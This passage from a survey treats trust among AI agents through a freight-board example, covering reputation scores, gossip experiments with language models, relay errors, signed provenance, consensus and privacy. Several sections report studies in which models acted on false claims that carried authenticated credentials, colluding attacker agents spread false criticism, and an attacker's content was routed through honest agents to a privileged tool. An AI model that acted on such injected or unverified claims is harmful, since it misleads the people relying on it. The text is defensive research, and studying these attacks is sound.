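An attacker needs fewer accomplices to make false complaints. Five false complaints would lower the score of the carrier with eight good trips and two bad ones from 0.75 to 9/17 = 0.53, below the level at which shippers should book. An operator can accept complaints only from parties to a confirmed booking and give each shipper one vote per carrier, so that an attacker has to make and pay for real bookings.

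A shipper can also rely more on its own experience. Gaur and colleagues combine the two sources as

α × own experience + (1 − α) × others' reports,

where α rises from 0 towards 1 as the shipper deals with the carrier more often. In their illustration, α rises by 0.01 per deal. That seems too slow, because after ten deals a shipper would still base 90% of its judgement on what others reported.

### Small honest deals before one large fraud

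Suppose a carrier delivers 20 pallets worth 1 each and then steals a shipment worth 400. Its beta score falls only from 0.95 to 0.91. If the board weights each outcome by its value, the score falls to 21/422, or 0.05.

Gaur and colleagues also recommend weighting deals by value, but their formula does so only mildly. It gives a weight of 0.52 to a deal worth 100 and 0.92 to a deal worth 2,500, so a deal 25 times as large counts less than twice as much. A carrier could therefore build a reputation on small loads much more cheaply than it should be able to.

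Even the right weights lower a carrier's score only after the theft, and a carrier that plans to disappear doesn't mind a bad score. A limit on advance payments works better. As *AgentValve* points out, a reputation score alone doesn't limit how much money a buyer's agent may risk. The repeated-game condition suggests capping advance payments at the value of the carrier's future bookings. With a δ of 0.9, a carrier that earns 10 per period has future bookings worth 90, so shippers' combined outstanding advances to it should never exceed 90.

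The operator has to track the total each carrier takes, because shippers can't see one another's payments. Otherwise, a carrier could take 40 from each of ten shippers on Thursday and send no trucks, and none of the shippers could report it until Friday.

### Making honest ratings worthwhile

These defences still depend on shippers' reports, which take effort to write and may help competitors. *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (Jurca and Faltings, 2007) explains how to reward honesty when nobody can check a report directly. The right method depends on whether the provider treats all its customers alike.

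A route-planning program usually serves all customers equally well, since it runs the same code for everyone. One customer's experience is therefore evidence about the next customer's, and a market can pay customers according to how well their reports match. Suppose half the programs on a market plan 90% of trips correctly and the other half plan 40% correctly. A customer that received a good plan estimates a 0.75 chance that the next customer will also receive one, compared with 0.47 after a bad plan.

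Now suppose the market pays a customer 1 if it and another customer both report a good plan, 1.5 if both report a bad one, and nothing if they disagree. If the other customer is honest, the expected payments are:

| What the customer received | Reports "good" | Reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good plan | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Bad plan | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The honest report pays more in both cases. But if everyone always reported "bad", they would all earn 1.5 every time, so colluding customers could do better than honest ones. Losing 0.37 would not deter a rival that gains 5 from a false complaint, so the market would have to make the payments about 14 times as large.

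This method suits carriers less well, because a carrier can take care with one load and neglect the next. One shipper's bad trip may then reveal little about another's. For such markets, Jurca and Faltings propose a different procedure:

1. Before the board asks the shipper anything, the carrier can admit that it failed and refund the shipper.
2. If the carrier claims success, the board asks the shipper for a rating.
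3. If the shipper disagrees, the board records the bad rating, which costs the carrier future business, and also charges the shipper a small fine.

Suppose the refund is 20, a bad rating costs the carrier 30 and the fine is 2. After a failure, a carrier that expects a complaint will admit it, because a refund costs less than a bad rating. A shipper that doesn't expect to use the carrier again will stay silent to avoid the fine, and a carrier that knows this will deny the failure. But a regular customer has a reason to complain. If one complaint convinces the carrier to admit its next failure, the shipper pays 2 now to gain 20 later, which is worthwhile if the chance of another failure is above 10%.

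The shipper in effect builds a reputation for honest complaints. Jurca and Faltings use this to prove a limit on how much cheating can go unreported. The limit is tighter when shippers have good alternatives, because they can leave a carrier that cheats them.

The fine deters careless or opportunistic complaints, but not a determined rival. In this example, a rival that books a truck and complains falsely pays 2, while the carrier loses 30. A larger fine would deter the rival but also discourage honest complaints, so the operator would do better to investigate shippers that complain much more often than others.

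### Gossip among language models

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models cooperate more when they can gossip. In the main game, nine agents played 36 rounds. In each round, one agent could pay 1 to give another agent 5. No pair met twice, so the recipient could never repay the donor directly. However, a donor became a recipient the next time it played.

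In the version with gossip, the recipient published a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and all agents could read it later. The prompts told the agents to maximise their own long-term payoff, with a discount factor δ of 0.99. If others give only to agents with a good reputation, giving lowers an agent's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 5 at the next turn, so giving is worthwhile when 5δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.2.

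The researchers ran each version five times per model. The table shows how often donors gave:

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
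| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |

Every model gave more often with gossip. As theory predicts, most models stopped giving when the prompt announced a last round, even though all the games had the same length. In the last round, nobody has a reason to give, so a good reputation is worthless in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An operator therefore has reason to be careful with a carrier's agent that knows when its contract ends.

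The effect is large, but its size for a given model is uncertain. With only five runs, the standard errors for Gemini and Qwen were more than 20 percentage points. In a second game, where both agents chose simultaneously, Llama with gossip cooperated only 17% of the time, while DeepSeek's reasoning model with gossip again reached 100%.

Zhu and colleagues also added two attackers that gave nothing, praised each other and falsely criticised the other agents. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers because the ordinary agents compared the gossip with their own experience. When the researchers replaced each message with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless they told the agents which number meant "good". The ERC-8004 registries have much the same problem because they mix scales.

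These results are encouraging for the freight board, but the game made honesty easy. A recipient gained nothing directly by lying about its donor, whereas a carrier can win a booking by lying about a competitor. The prompts also reminded agents that messages were permanent and might affect how others treated them.

Gossip can also be private. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), an agent decides after each interaction whether to gossip and then chooses a listener. The target of a false complaint may never hear about it and so have no chance to answer it, which is a good reason for a board to keep complaints public.

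Gossip can be useful even when many informants lie. Quattrociocchi and Conte (2011), in *Exploiting Reputation in Distributed Virtual Environments*, simulated a market of simple programs in which buyers shared either only their own opinions or also what they had heard from others. Buyers that passed on hearsay made better purchases than the others until about 60% of informants were lying. That figure depends on the simulated market, so an operator shouldn't use it as a safety margin.

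### What a record means after a model change

A score based on past trips is useful only if the agent that earned it resembles the one now taking bookings. A company can replace the language model behind its agent overnight and keep the same name, address and ratings. *Governable Individuals* (2026) describes this weakness in registered agent names, which can stay in use after the underlying system has been replaced.

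Suppose an agent has 98 good outcomes and 2 bad ones, for a beta score of 0.97. Its owner then switches to a cheaper model that is right only 60% of the time. After 20 more trips, 12 of them with good outcomes, the score is still 0.91. A shipper that looked only at those 20 trips would calculate a score of 0.59.

The board can make old outcomes count for less. If it multiplies all earlier counts by 0.9 after each trip, the score falls to about 0.62 after the same 20 trips. But every carrier's score then rests on the equivalent of ten trips, so luck matters more. Old frauds also count for less, and after a cheat behaves well for 20 trips, its last fraud has only 12% of its original weight.

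Mittal proposes that when an agent's model changes, earlier evidence about the agent should expire and a new check should follow. This is more precise than gradual forgetting, but it requires detecting the change, and Mittal points out that no current protocol does this. Owners who would lose a good record also have a reason to hide the change, and might even delay an upgrade that would improve the agent.

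Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* that EigenTrust and similar systems assume fairly stable identities and don't directly address agents whose code has been replaced or whose behaviour varies by subject. They propose a separate score for each subject, and a verifiable link between the responsible user, the agent's code and the identity that others hold accountable.

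By the same idea, the freight board could keep two records for each company. The record of whether the company owns trucks and pays refunds should survive a model change, because those things have little to do with its language model. The record of whether its agent reads the schedule correctly should restart, because that does depend on the model, with a short test to spare an honest company the full dues of a newcomer. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) outlines, but doesn't carry out, a similar comparison that would put the same questions to an agent before and after moving it to another model.

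The company behind an agent can change too. In ERC-8004, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer. A transfer clears the agent's payment address but leaves the ratings under the same agent number. A false carrier could therefore buy a good record, so a board that allows transfers should treat the new owner as a newcomer.

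## What happens when agents relay or combine one another's claims?

A carrier's record helps a shipper judge the carrier's own posts, but much of what reaches the shipper's agent is second-hand. One agent may read the carrier's schedule, a second may turn it into an offer, and a third may match the offer to a load. If each step is right 85% of the time and errors are independent, all three are right

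0.85³ ≈ 61%

of the time. Mittal gives the same figure for three agents reviewing a contract, and notes that each of them may return a confident answer, so no step reports any trouble. To get the whole chain right 85% of the time, each agent would have to be right about 95% of the time.

The 61% figure assumes that the three agents fail independently. The chain would be right 85% of the time if they always failed on the same occasions, but only 55% of the time if no two ever failed together.

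### What gets lost on the way

For a good model, passing on a message is easier than doing a task. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had language models pass on work instructions containing twelve facts, six times in a row. A strong model kept at least 97% of the facts in every message format tested, while a small model with 1.5 billion parameters kept 61% to 82%, depending on the format.

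Zeng also replaced a person's name with a wrong one halfway along the small model's chains, and the wrong name remained at the end of 83% to 100% of them. Nothing else in the message indicated the right name, so the relays could not have corrected the error, and copying accurately meant passing it on.

*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) reports much heavier losses. When a short news article with 26 marked details was passed through 100 steps of Gemini 3.0 Flash, an average of 8.8 details survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Names and places tended to last, while hedges, quotations and attributions dropped out. On the freight board, "12 pallets probably free, according to the night driver" could arrive as "12 pallets free", which sounds more reliable because the reasons for doubt are gone.

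The chains differed in length, but the instructions probably mattered too. Zeng told each model to reissue the complete message, whereas Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for "the important parts". *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) criticises an earlier relay experiment for telling agents to be as accurate as possible, because the result then reflects obedience to the prompt. That objection is fair for a study of how agents naturally behave, but the same effect gives operators a reason to include the instruction. In Zeng's test, the strong model lost nothing over six steps when told to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) likewise found that restrictive prompts and less random output reduce distortion. The safest course is to forward the carrier's original post along with any summary.

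### Gossip and signed provenance

In a *gossip protocol*, each agent regularly exchanges news with a few randomly chosen others, which pass it on. If every informed agent tells one other per round, the number of informed agents can double each round, so news could reach 1,000 agents in as few as ten rounds. The protocol needs no central server, and news still spreads if some agents fail.

A false post spreads as fast as a true one. Habiba and Khan (2025) point out in *Revisiting Gossip Protocols* that these protocols pass information on without checking it, and that a correction has to spread the same way but starts later. They suggest signatures, details of sources and confidence, and accepting news only once several peers corroborate it. Corroboration is weak by itself, because five peers may all be repeating one carrier's post.

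*Provenance*, a record of where a claim came from and who handled it, lets the receiver count a claim's original sources rather than the agents that repeated it. The agent that makes the original post signs it, and every relay attaches the signed original to its own version. The signature doesn't cover a relay's summary, so if a relay forwards only the summary, the receiver can't trace the claim back to the signed original. Yang and colleagues warn that even when each exchange is valid on its own, a summary or a delegated task can lose the origin that a later decision depends on.

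*Pramana* (2026) proposes an extension to A2A and MCP that would attach a signed envelope to each claim, with a fingerprint of the claim's source. An agent citing only itself would count as weak support, and a third party's measurement as strong support. If nobody finished checking a claim by a deadline, it would be marked unverifiable.

A claim with verified provenance can still come from a liar, and language models may give provenance too much weight. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models claims that would justify an action such as a payment. When a false claim came with authenticated, delegated authority, Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron 3 Super chose the action 33 to 42 percentage points more often. The increase was similar when the claim was true, so the credentials made the models more trusting but no better at telling true claims from false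 ones. The models could not have told them apart, since they saw the same text in both cases.

The effect varies by model. In a separate test of verified identity, Nemotron went from acting on half of the false claims to none, while Claude still acted on none and Llama 4 Maverick still acted on 98%.

An ordinary program should therefore check the signatures. When the proof of authority was invalid, Nemotron and Llama still requested the action in just over half of cases, but a fixed check in the payment tool blocked every request. The same check will accept a false claim with enough valid signatures. Requiring two signatures out of three forces an attacker to compromise two signers instead of one. If each signer has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the chance of a valid false proof falls from 10% to 2.8%.

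### When does a second opinion help?

Suppose three agents independently report whether a truck is at the depot, and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

If five agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 94% of the time. Shared errors can make a chain of relayed claims more reliable, but they reduce the benefit of voting. Three agents that share all their errors are right or wrong together, so their majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single agent.

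Voting also requires reasonably accurate agents. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time. Weak voters can also make the result less accurate than a good agent's answer alone. If an agent that is right 95% of the time votes with two that are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 82% of the time.

### Medians and trimmed means

When agents report numbers, the receiver needs to combine them in a way that one absurd value can't distort. Suppose five agents report how many free pallet places a truck has. Four honest agents report 11, 12, 12 and 13, and a dishonest one reports 60.

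| Method | Result with one liar | Result if a second agent (one of those reporting 12) also says 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 21.6 | 31.2 |
| Median (the middle value) | 12 | 13 |
| Trimmed mean (drop the highest and lowest, average the rest) | 12.3 | 28.3 |

The trimmed mean uses more of the honest reports than the median, which helps when those reports vary a little. It fails when the liars on one side outnumber the values dropped from that side. The median stays within the range of the honest reports as long as liars are a minority. Liars can still move it within that range, and in the table the second liar shifts it from 12 to 13. When three of the five agents lie, the median is 60.

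### Why agreement needs more honest agents

A shipper that combines reports for its own use needs an honest majority. The requirement is stricter if several agents must all reach the same answer, for example if three computers keep copies of the freight board and must agree on who booked a truck.

The difficulty is that a faulty agent can tell different agents different things. Suppose computer A hears from C that Smith booked the truck, while B claims that C named Jones. Either C told two stories or B is lying about what C said, and A can't tell which. A fourth computer would give A another account to compare. In general, agreement among N agents without signed messages is possible only if

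N ≥ 3B + 1,

where B is the number of *Byzantine* agents, those that may behave in any way at all, including lying selectively. One faulty agent requires a group of at least four, and three require ten. Signatures ease the problem, because B would have to show C's signed message, and two conflicting messages signed by C would expose C.

The bound means that a suitable procedure exists, but language models don't necessarily follow one. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of Qwen3 models to agree on a number. No agent was faulty or had a preference about the number, yet only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The rate fell from 46.6% for groups of four to 33.3% for groups of sixteen. Warning the larger model that liars might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none. Faulty agents, when added, mostly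 stalled the discussion and rarely steered it to a bad value.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, added a filter similar to a trimmed mean. Before each round, a program removed the B highest and B lowest proposals and passed the rest to the model. With 15 honest agents and 2 faulty ones, agreement rose from 10% of runs to 100%. The 10% is uncertain because it comes from only ten runs, and a less random setting of the same model gave 80%. With the filter, agreement was at least 90% in every setting tested. The filter also worked when it removed six values from each end although at most four agents were faulty. This is useful because an operator seldom knows exactly how many agents are faulty.

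The faulty agents were easy to filter out because they pushed towards extreme values, which the filter removes, and nobody had told them about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a liar proposing values within the honest range could evade it. Their test also measured whether the agents agreed on a number, and there was no right number. If the board's computers only need to agree on a booking, an operator would do better to use a conventional program than to have language models discuss it.

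### Defences that agents learn

In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, agents learn by trial and error to earn rewards, and may learn to rely on each other's messages. An attacker that alters those messages can make these agents perform worse than agents that never communicate.

Some defences train a detector. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026) describes one that finds malicious messages and tries to restore them, and another that trains a classifier to label them. According to the paper, such methods usually add communication stages and overhead. A detector trained on known attacks may miss new ones.

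Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, avoid having to identify the false messages:

1. During training, an agent learns to act on a small random selection of the messages it receives, such as two.
2. In use, it works out what it would do for every possible selection of that size.
3. It takes the majority choice, or the median if the action is a number, such as a speed.

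In a group of nine, an agent receives eight messages, which make 28 pairs. If two messages are false, the other six still make 15 pairs, more than half the total, so the median action across all pairs must lie within the range that honest messages alone would produce, whatever the attacker writes. With three false messages, only 10 pairs are free of false data, and the guarantee no longer holds. An agent that considers one message at a time is protected as long as fewer than half are false, but it can't combine information from several messages, so it performs worse when nobody is attacking.

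Sun and colleagues tested this defence on nine agents collecting food and ten managing stock. With one or two attackers, the defended agents earned about as much as with none. With three attackers, more than the guarantee covers, they still did better than the other agents. Agents trained against simulated attackers, a common alternative, did no better than undefended ones.

These results are strong for the settings tested, but the method assumes that honest messages overlap. If only one agent has seen the food, the vote may discard the only useful report. Attacks are also improving. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) reports attacks on one agent's incoming messages that do more damage, even to the more robust communication methods.

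### Do different language models make different mistakes?

A shipper who asks models from several companies may not get independent opinions, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

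Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. The fact that two models come from different companies is therefore poor evidence that their answers are independent.

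Random guessing is a weak baseline for judging how often two models make the same mistake, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by comparing a pair's agreement on a wrong answer with how often other models give that answer. But a shipper loses money on a shared mistake whether it comes from similar training or from a misleading post.

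Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a vote. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation φ of 0.391, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. The number of independent votes that k such judges are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

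which for nine judges is 2.2. However many judges join, the figure can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were right in only 90.9% of cases. On two further sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

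Kohli chose sentences on which people often disagree and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some answers counted as errors may be defensible readings. The figure of 2.2 may not apply to a plain question such as whether a truck is at the depot. Newer models have also replaced those in both studies, but they may be no more independent of one another if more accurate models tend to share more errors.

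The shipper has more control over the evidence than over the models. One model that reads the truck's tracker, the depot's gate log and the carrier's schedule has three sources, whereas nine models that read only the schedule have one and will all be wrong if it is out of date.

### Trusted agents that pass on untrusted claims

Suppose a shipper trusts a broker's agent because 95% of the messages the agent passes on match what it received. The agent forwards a post from an unknown carrier, and posts from such carriers are true 60% of the time. The chance that the post is true and was forwarded accurately is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, well below the 0.73 at which a booking pays. If the shipper treats the post as 95% likely to be true, it will book and, on average, lose money.

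This is *transitive trust*. The shipper trusts the broker and the broker accepts the carrier's post, so the shipper ends up trusting the carrier. EigenTrust passes trust along in this way on purpose, but it would use ratings of the carrier itself, whereas here the carrier benefits from the broker's reputation without having earned it.

Relayed information can cause errors even when no agent is lying. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes an agent that takes the wrong user number from a conversation and passes it to a second agent, which assumes the number is valid and looks up the wrong person's accounts. An attacker can also exploit this relaying. Yang and colleagues cite work in which an attacker's content passes through honest specialist agents to a tool with special privileges.

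The receiver should keep two estimates for each agent, one for how faithfully it relays claims and one for how well it checks them. For example, when a broker relays a carrier's post about a truck, the shipper should treat the post as if it had come directly from the carrier, unless the broker says that it checked the truck and how.

### Agents that confirm each other in a circle

A claim can also return to an agent that relayed it and look like new evidence. Suppose directory A lists a carrier as insured because the carrier said so, and directory B copies the entry. When A next reviews its entries, it finds the same entry in B and marks the insurance as confirmed.

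The false confidence can grow quickly. Suppose a shipper initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the carrier is insured, and each report is right 80% of the time. One report that the carrier is insured raises the chance to 80%, and five independent reports that agree would raise it to 99.9%. If all five are the same report passed around among agents, the chance is still 80%, but an agent that counts each repetition as new evidence will act as though it were nearly certain.

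Agents can detect circular confirmation if each one records what its check relied on. For a claim about insurance, for example, the trail might lead from A to B and back to A without reaching anyone who saw a policy. An agent should count only distinct original sources and give no weight to a confirmation that depends on its own earlier claim.

Agents can also avoid influencing each other. Under *The Civilization Framework* (2026), each side investigates before it sees the other's claim, and verifiers try to disprove a claim instead of confirming it. The framework treats the errors of the two investigations as uncorrelated, which is too optimistic if both investigators run on similar models or consult the same directory.

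Adding more verifiers won't help if they are poor at checking. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) notes that weak verifiers let through false results, which then spread by consensus, and recommends running a piece of work and observing its effects where possible. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) requires a check to observe the result by a different path from the one that produced it. Under that rule, an agent would check the carrier's insurance by asking the insurer.

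## How can agents share data without informing eavesdroppers?

Most of the checks described so far require a carrier to disclose more information, such as tracking data, trip records or the sources of a claim, and a rival can use much of this too. On the freight board, a carrier's expected gain from posting is still 10 − 15p, where p is the chance that a rival reads the post. The carrier can lower p or make the post less useful to the rival, but it has to tell shippers enough to win the booking.

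| Measure | What it hides | From whom | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | The whole post | Anyone the board hasn't admitted | Bookings from shippers outside the group |
| Encryption | The content of a message | Anyone who carries or intercepts it | Some computing, and keys to look after |
| Delay | Recent events | Everyone, until the delay ends | Offers may expire before anyone sees them |
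| Coarser data | Exact figures | Everyone | Shippers may not know whether a load fits |
| Added noise | Exact figures | Everyone | Some honest posts are wrong |

### Restricting who reads the post

The board's operator can show posts only to registered shippers, much as an A2A server can show a fuller agent card only to clients that log in. This protects the carrier only if the registered shippers keep the posts to themselves. Suppose each shipper has an independent 5% chance of passing a post to the rival. With 20 shippers, the probability p that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, and the carrier gains 0.4 per post on average. With 22 shippers, p is 0.68 and the carrier loses money on average by posting.

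A smaller group leaks less but may not include anyone with a load for Friday. The carrier could first show the post to its five most regular customers, which keeps p at 0.23, and show it to the others only if none of the five books.

### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption hides a message's content from anyone who intercepts it, including the company that runs the network. It doesn't hide when the message is sent, how long it is or, usually, who receives it.

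Suppose a carrier has spare space on 30% of days. It sends a burst of encrypted messages to its regular shippers on 90% of those days and on 10% of other days. An observer who sees a burst can raise its estimate that the carrier has space from 30% to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 79%,

without decrypting anything.

The carrier can remove this cue by sending each of its 12 regular shippers a message of the same length every hour, sending meaningless text when it has nothing to offer. That takes 288 messages a day, nearly all of them meaningless, and delays a real offer by half an hour on average. The observer can still see which shippers the carrier deals with, unless the messages pass through a relay that mixes them with other companies' traffic.

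### Later, coarser or noisier data

A delay works well for data that stays useful to shippers longer than to rivals. If the board publishes trip records a month late, shippers can still judge a carrier's reliability, while a rival learns only where the trucks went last month. Delaying an offer does much more harm, because another customer may take the space before shippers see the offer.

A carrier that needs to post today can post a less precise figure. Suppose a truck may have any number of free places from 1 to 16, all equally likely. Information theory measures what a post reveals in *bits*, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. An exact figure reduces 16 possibilities to one and so reveals

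log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

If the carrier posts only one of four equal bands, such as "9 to 12", four possibilities remain, and the post reveals log₂(16/4) = 2 bits. A shipper with 10 pallets has only a 3 in 4 chance of fitting them in this truck, so it has to ask the carrier.

Sharing fewer bits doesn't necessarily reduce the harm. A rival that only wants to know whether the truck is more than half empty can learn this from the band as well as from the exact figure. It can also recover the two missing bits with two questions by posing as a shipper and asking whether 11 pallets would fit, then asking about 12 if the answer is yes or 10 if it is no. A change of band can also reveal the exact figure. If the rival books one place and the post changes from "9 to 12" to "5 to 8", the rival knows that exactly 8 places are left.

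Alternatively, the carrier can add noise to its true figure, such as a random whole number from −2 to 2. This reveals about 1.9 bits, almost the same as the four bands. But when the carrier posts 12, the shipper faces a 40% chance that the truck has fewer than 12 places. Other agents also can't tell such an error from a lie, so the board would have to allow for it when recording whether a carrier was honest.

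If the carrier draws a new random number every hour, a rival can average out the noise, and with 24 posts it will identify the true figure about 92% of the time. The carrier should therefore draw the number once and keep it until its capacity changes.

Noise works better for totals than for individual offers, because the errors largely cancel. If 100 carriers each add noise this way, their total is typically off by about 14 places, compared with an average total of 850. *Differential privacy* is a formal version of this method, in which enough noise is added to guarantee that any one participant's data can change the probability of a published result by only a limited factor.

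### Commit and reveal

Some data has to stay secret only until everyone has acted. Suppose a shipper invites bids for carrying 12 pallets. If carriers post their prices openly, the last one to bid can look at the others and ask for 1 less. A *commit-and-reveal* procedure prevents this:

1. Each carrier chooses a price, say 300, and a long random number r.
2. It computes a hash of the price, r and its own public key. It posts this hash, called a *commitment*, before the deadline.
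3. After the deadline, it posts the price and r.
4. The board hashes the same three items again and rejects the bid if the result doesn't match the commitment.

The carrier can't change its bid after seeing the others, because it can't feasibly find another price and random number with the same hash.

The random number is necessary because there are few plausible prices. Without it, a rival could hash every whole number from 1 to 1,000 in a fraction of a second and see which result matched. The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which registers readable names for Ethereum accounts, uses a 32-byte random secret for this purpose. According to ENS's *ETH Registrar*, a buyer commits to the name, the future owner's address and the secret, waits at least 60 seconds and then reveals them. If the buyer requested the name openly instead, somebody could register it first and offer to sell it to them.

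The public key prevents copying. If a commitment contained only the price and r, a rival could copy it without being able to read it, wait for the honest carrier to reveal both numbers, and post them as its own. *Trustless parallel local search for effective distributed algorithm discovery* (Besarabov and Kolev, 2020) describes this attack on a proposed tournament in which agents submit encrypted predictions and later publish the decryption keys. To prevent it, each agent encrypts its public key together with its prediction and signs the package. On the freight board, a copied commitment would contain the honest carrier's key, so the board would reject it if anyone else posted it.

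Commit and reveal keeps data secret until the deadline, but *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026), a study of agents that coordinate through a blockchain, estimates that it doubles the transaction cost and adds a delay of at least one block. The study also warns that an agent may commit and then refuse to reveal. A carrier could exploit this by committing to bids of 280, 300 and 320 and opening only the highest one that would win. If the best competing bid is 310, it opens the 300 bid and earns 20 more than if it had committed only to 280. The study recommends a stake that the agent loses if it doesn't reveal. With a stake of 25 per commitment, the carrier would lose 50 on the two bids it left unopened.

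### Does commitment stop front-running?

Canidio and Danos (2023), in *Commitment Against Front-Running Attacks*, analyse how well commit and reveal works against front-running on Ethereum. In their model, an attacker who sees an honest user's message attacks if

qP > f,

where P is what the attack pays if it succeeds, q is the chance of overtaking the user and f is the fee for a fast message.

Suppose a contract pays 10 to the first account that names the correct warehouse out of 16. With q = 0.8 and f = 1, copying the answer earns the attacker 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 on average. If the contract requires a commitment that costs 0.5, the attacker has to commit to a guess before seeing the answer. With 16 equally likely answers, its expected gain is 7/16 − 0.5 = −0.06, so it doesn't attack. If it has already narrowed the answer down to two warehouses, it expects 7/2 − 0.5 = 3 and still attacks.

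Commitment therefore works best against attackers who depend most on the victim's data, and Canidio and Danos regard their attacks as the worst. It also allows honest competition, since two users who find the answer independently can both commit to it. When the possible answers are as easy to list as these, the commitment also needs a random value, which the simplest version of their protocol omits.

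The same method can protect a trader whose pending purchase would attract a sandwich attack. Bots see only a hash until she reveals her order, and by then a bot can buy ahead of her only if it has already committed to a purchase. In a version that *F3B* (2022) describes, the network also executes trades in the order it finalised their commitments, so a bot whose commitment is finalised after hers can't buy before her.

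A bot may not need to know the trader's exact order, though. If many people are buying a token, the bot can keep committing to purchases of that token and abandon the ones it can't use, provided commitments are cheap enough. The trader also has to wait, and the price may move against her in the meantime.

The existence of a commitment can also be a cue. Canidio and Danos describe a variation in which the user sends the commitment from a new address to a newly created contract. Observers can then see that someone has made a commitment, but not who made it or which application it is for.

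### Sending orders privately

Most traders who want protection use a simpler method called *private submission*. They send their orders directly to the firms that assemble blocks instead of putting them in the public waiting area. This hides the orders from bots that watch the waiting area, but the firms can still read them.

In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) looked for sandwich attacks on protected orders on six blockchains between July 2023 and June 2026. These blockchains limit front-running by private submission or other means.

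| Blockchain | Protection | Whom or what the trader has to trust | Attacks found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | Orders go to the next few block producers | Block producers | 28.0 million | Block producers, later trading apps |
| Tron | Orders are public, but the first to arrive goes first | The ordering rule | 38,567 | Faster bots win the race |
| Ethereum | Private submission | Block builders, and sometimes an auction's operator and bidders | 30,607 | Auctions reveal details of orders |
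| Base | One company orders all transactions | That company | 1,889 | A software fault, and predictable traders |
| Arbitrum | One company orders all transactions | That company | 0 | None found |
| Monad | Orders go to the next few block producers | Block producers | 0 | None found |

Ethereum's auctions let trading bots bid for the right to trade immediately after an order. This is usually harmless to the trader, who gets part of the proceeds. The bots need some information about the order to decide what to bid, and the auctions limit that information by the simple methods described above. One auction lets users choose which details to reveal, another mixes in imaginary orders and removes the trader's price limit, and a third gives full details only to approved bots. Private orders on Ethereum also became public when the network discarded a block containing them, which led to another 2,576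 attacks.

Attackers do have a harder time with private orders. On Ethereum, 91.9% of the attacks found on private orders were profitable, compared with 98.9% of attacks on public orders. The bot's trades came immediately before and after the victim's in only 0.25% of the private-order attacks, which suggests that the bots had limited information. The study doesn't report an attack rate per protected order, so a trader can't use it to estimate her risk. It also excludes bots with fewer than 100 attacks.

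Earlier papers reached conflicting conclusions, but Heimbach and colleagues' results fit both. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) found 3,126 private transactions on Ethereum that were sandwiched in November and December 2024, and one operator accounted for about 65% of the volume. In *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026), Gogol, Schneider and colleagues found that sandwich attacks were rare and mostly unprofitable on rollups, which are blockchains that process transactions separately and then record them on Ethereum. Base and Arbitrum are rollups, and bots on Base made only $2,416 after fees in three years.

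The absence of attacks on Arbitrum doesn't show that its design is safe, because Base has much the same design. Similarly, a carrier that sends its posts through one broker stops the rival from reading them on the board, but depends on the broker's staff and software to keep them private.

### LCGuard and shared working memory

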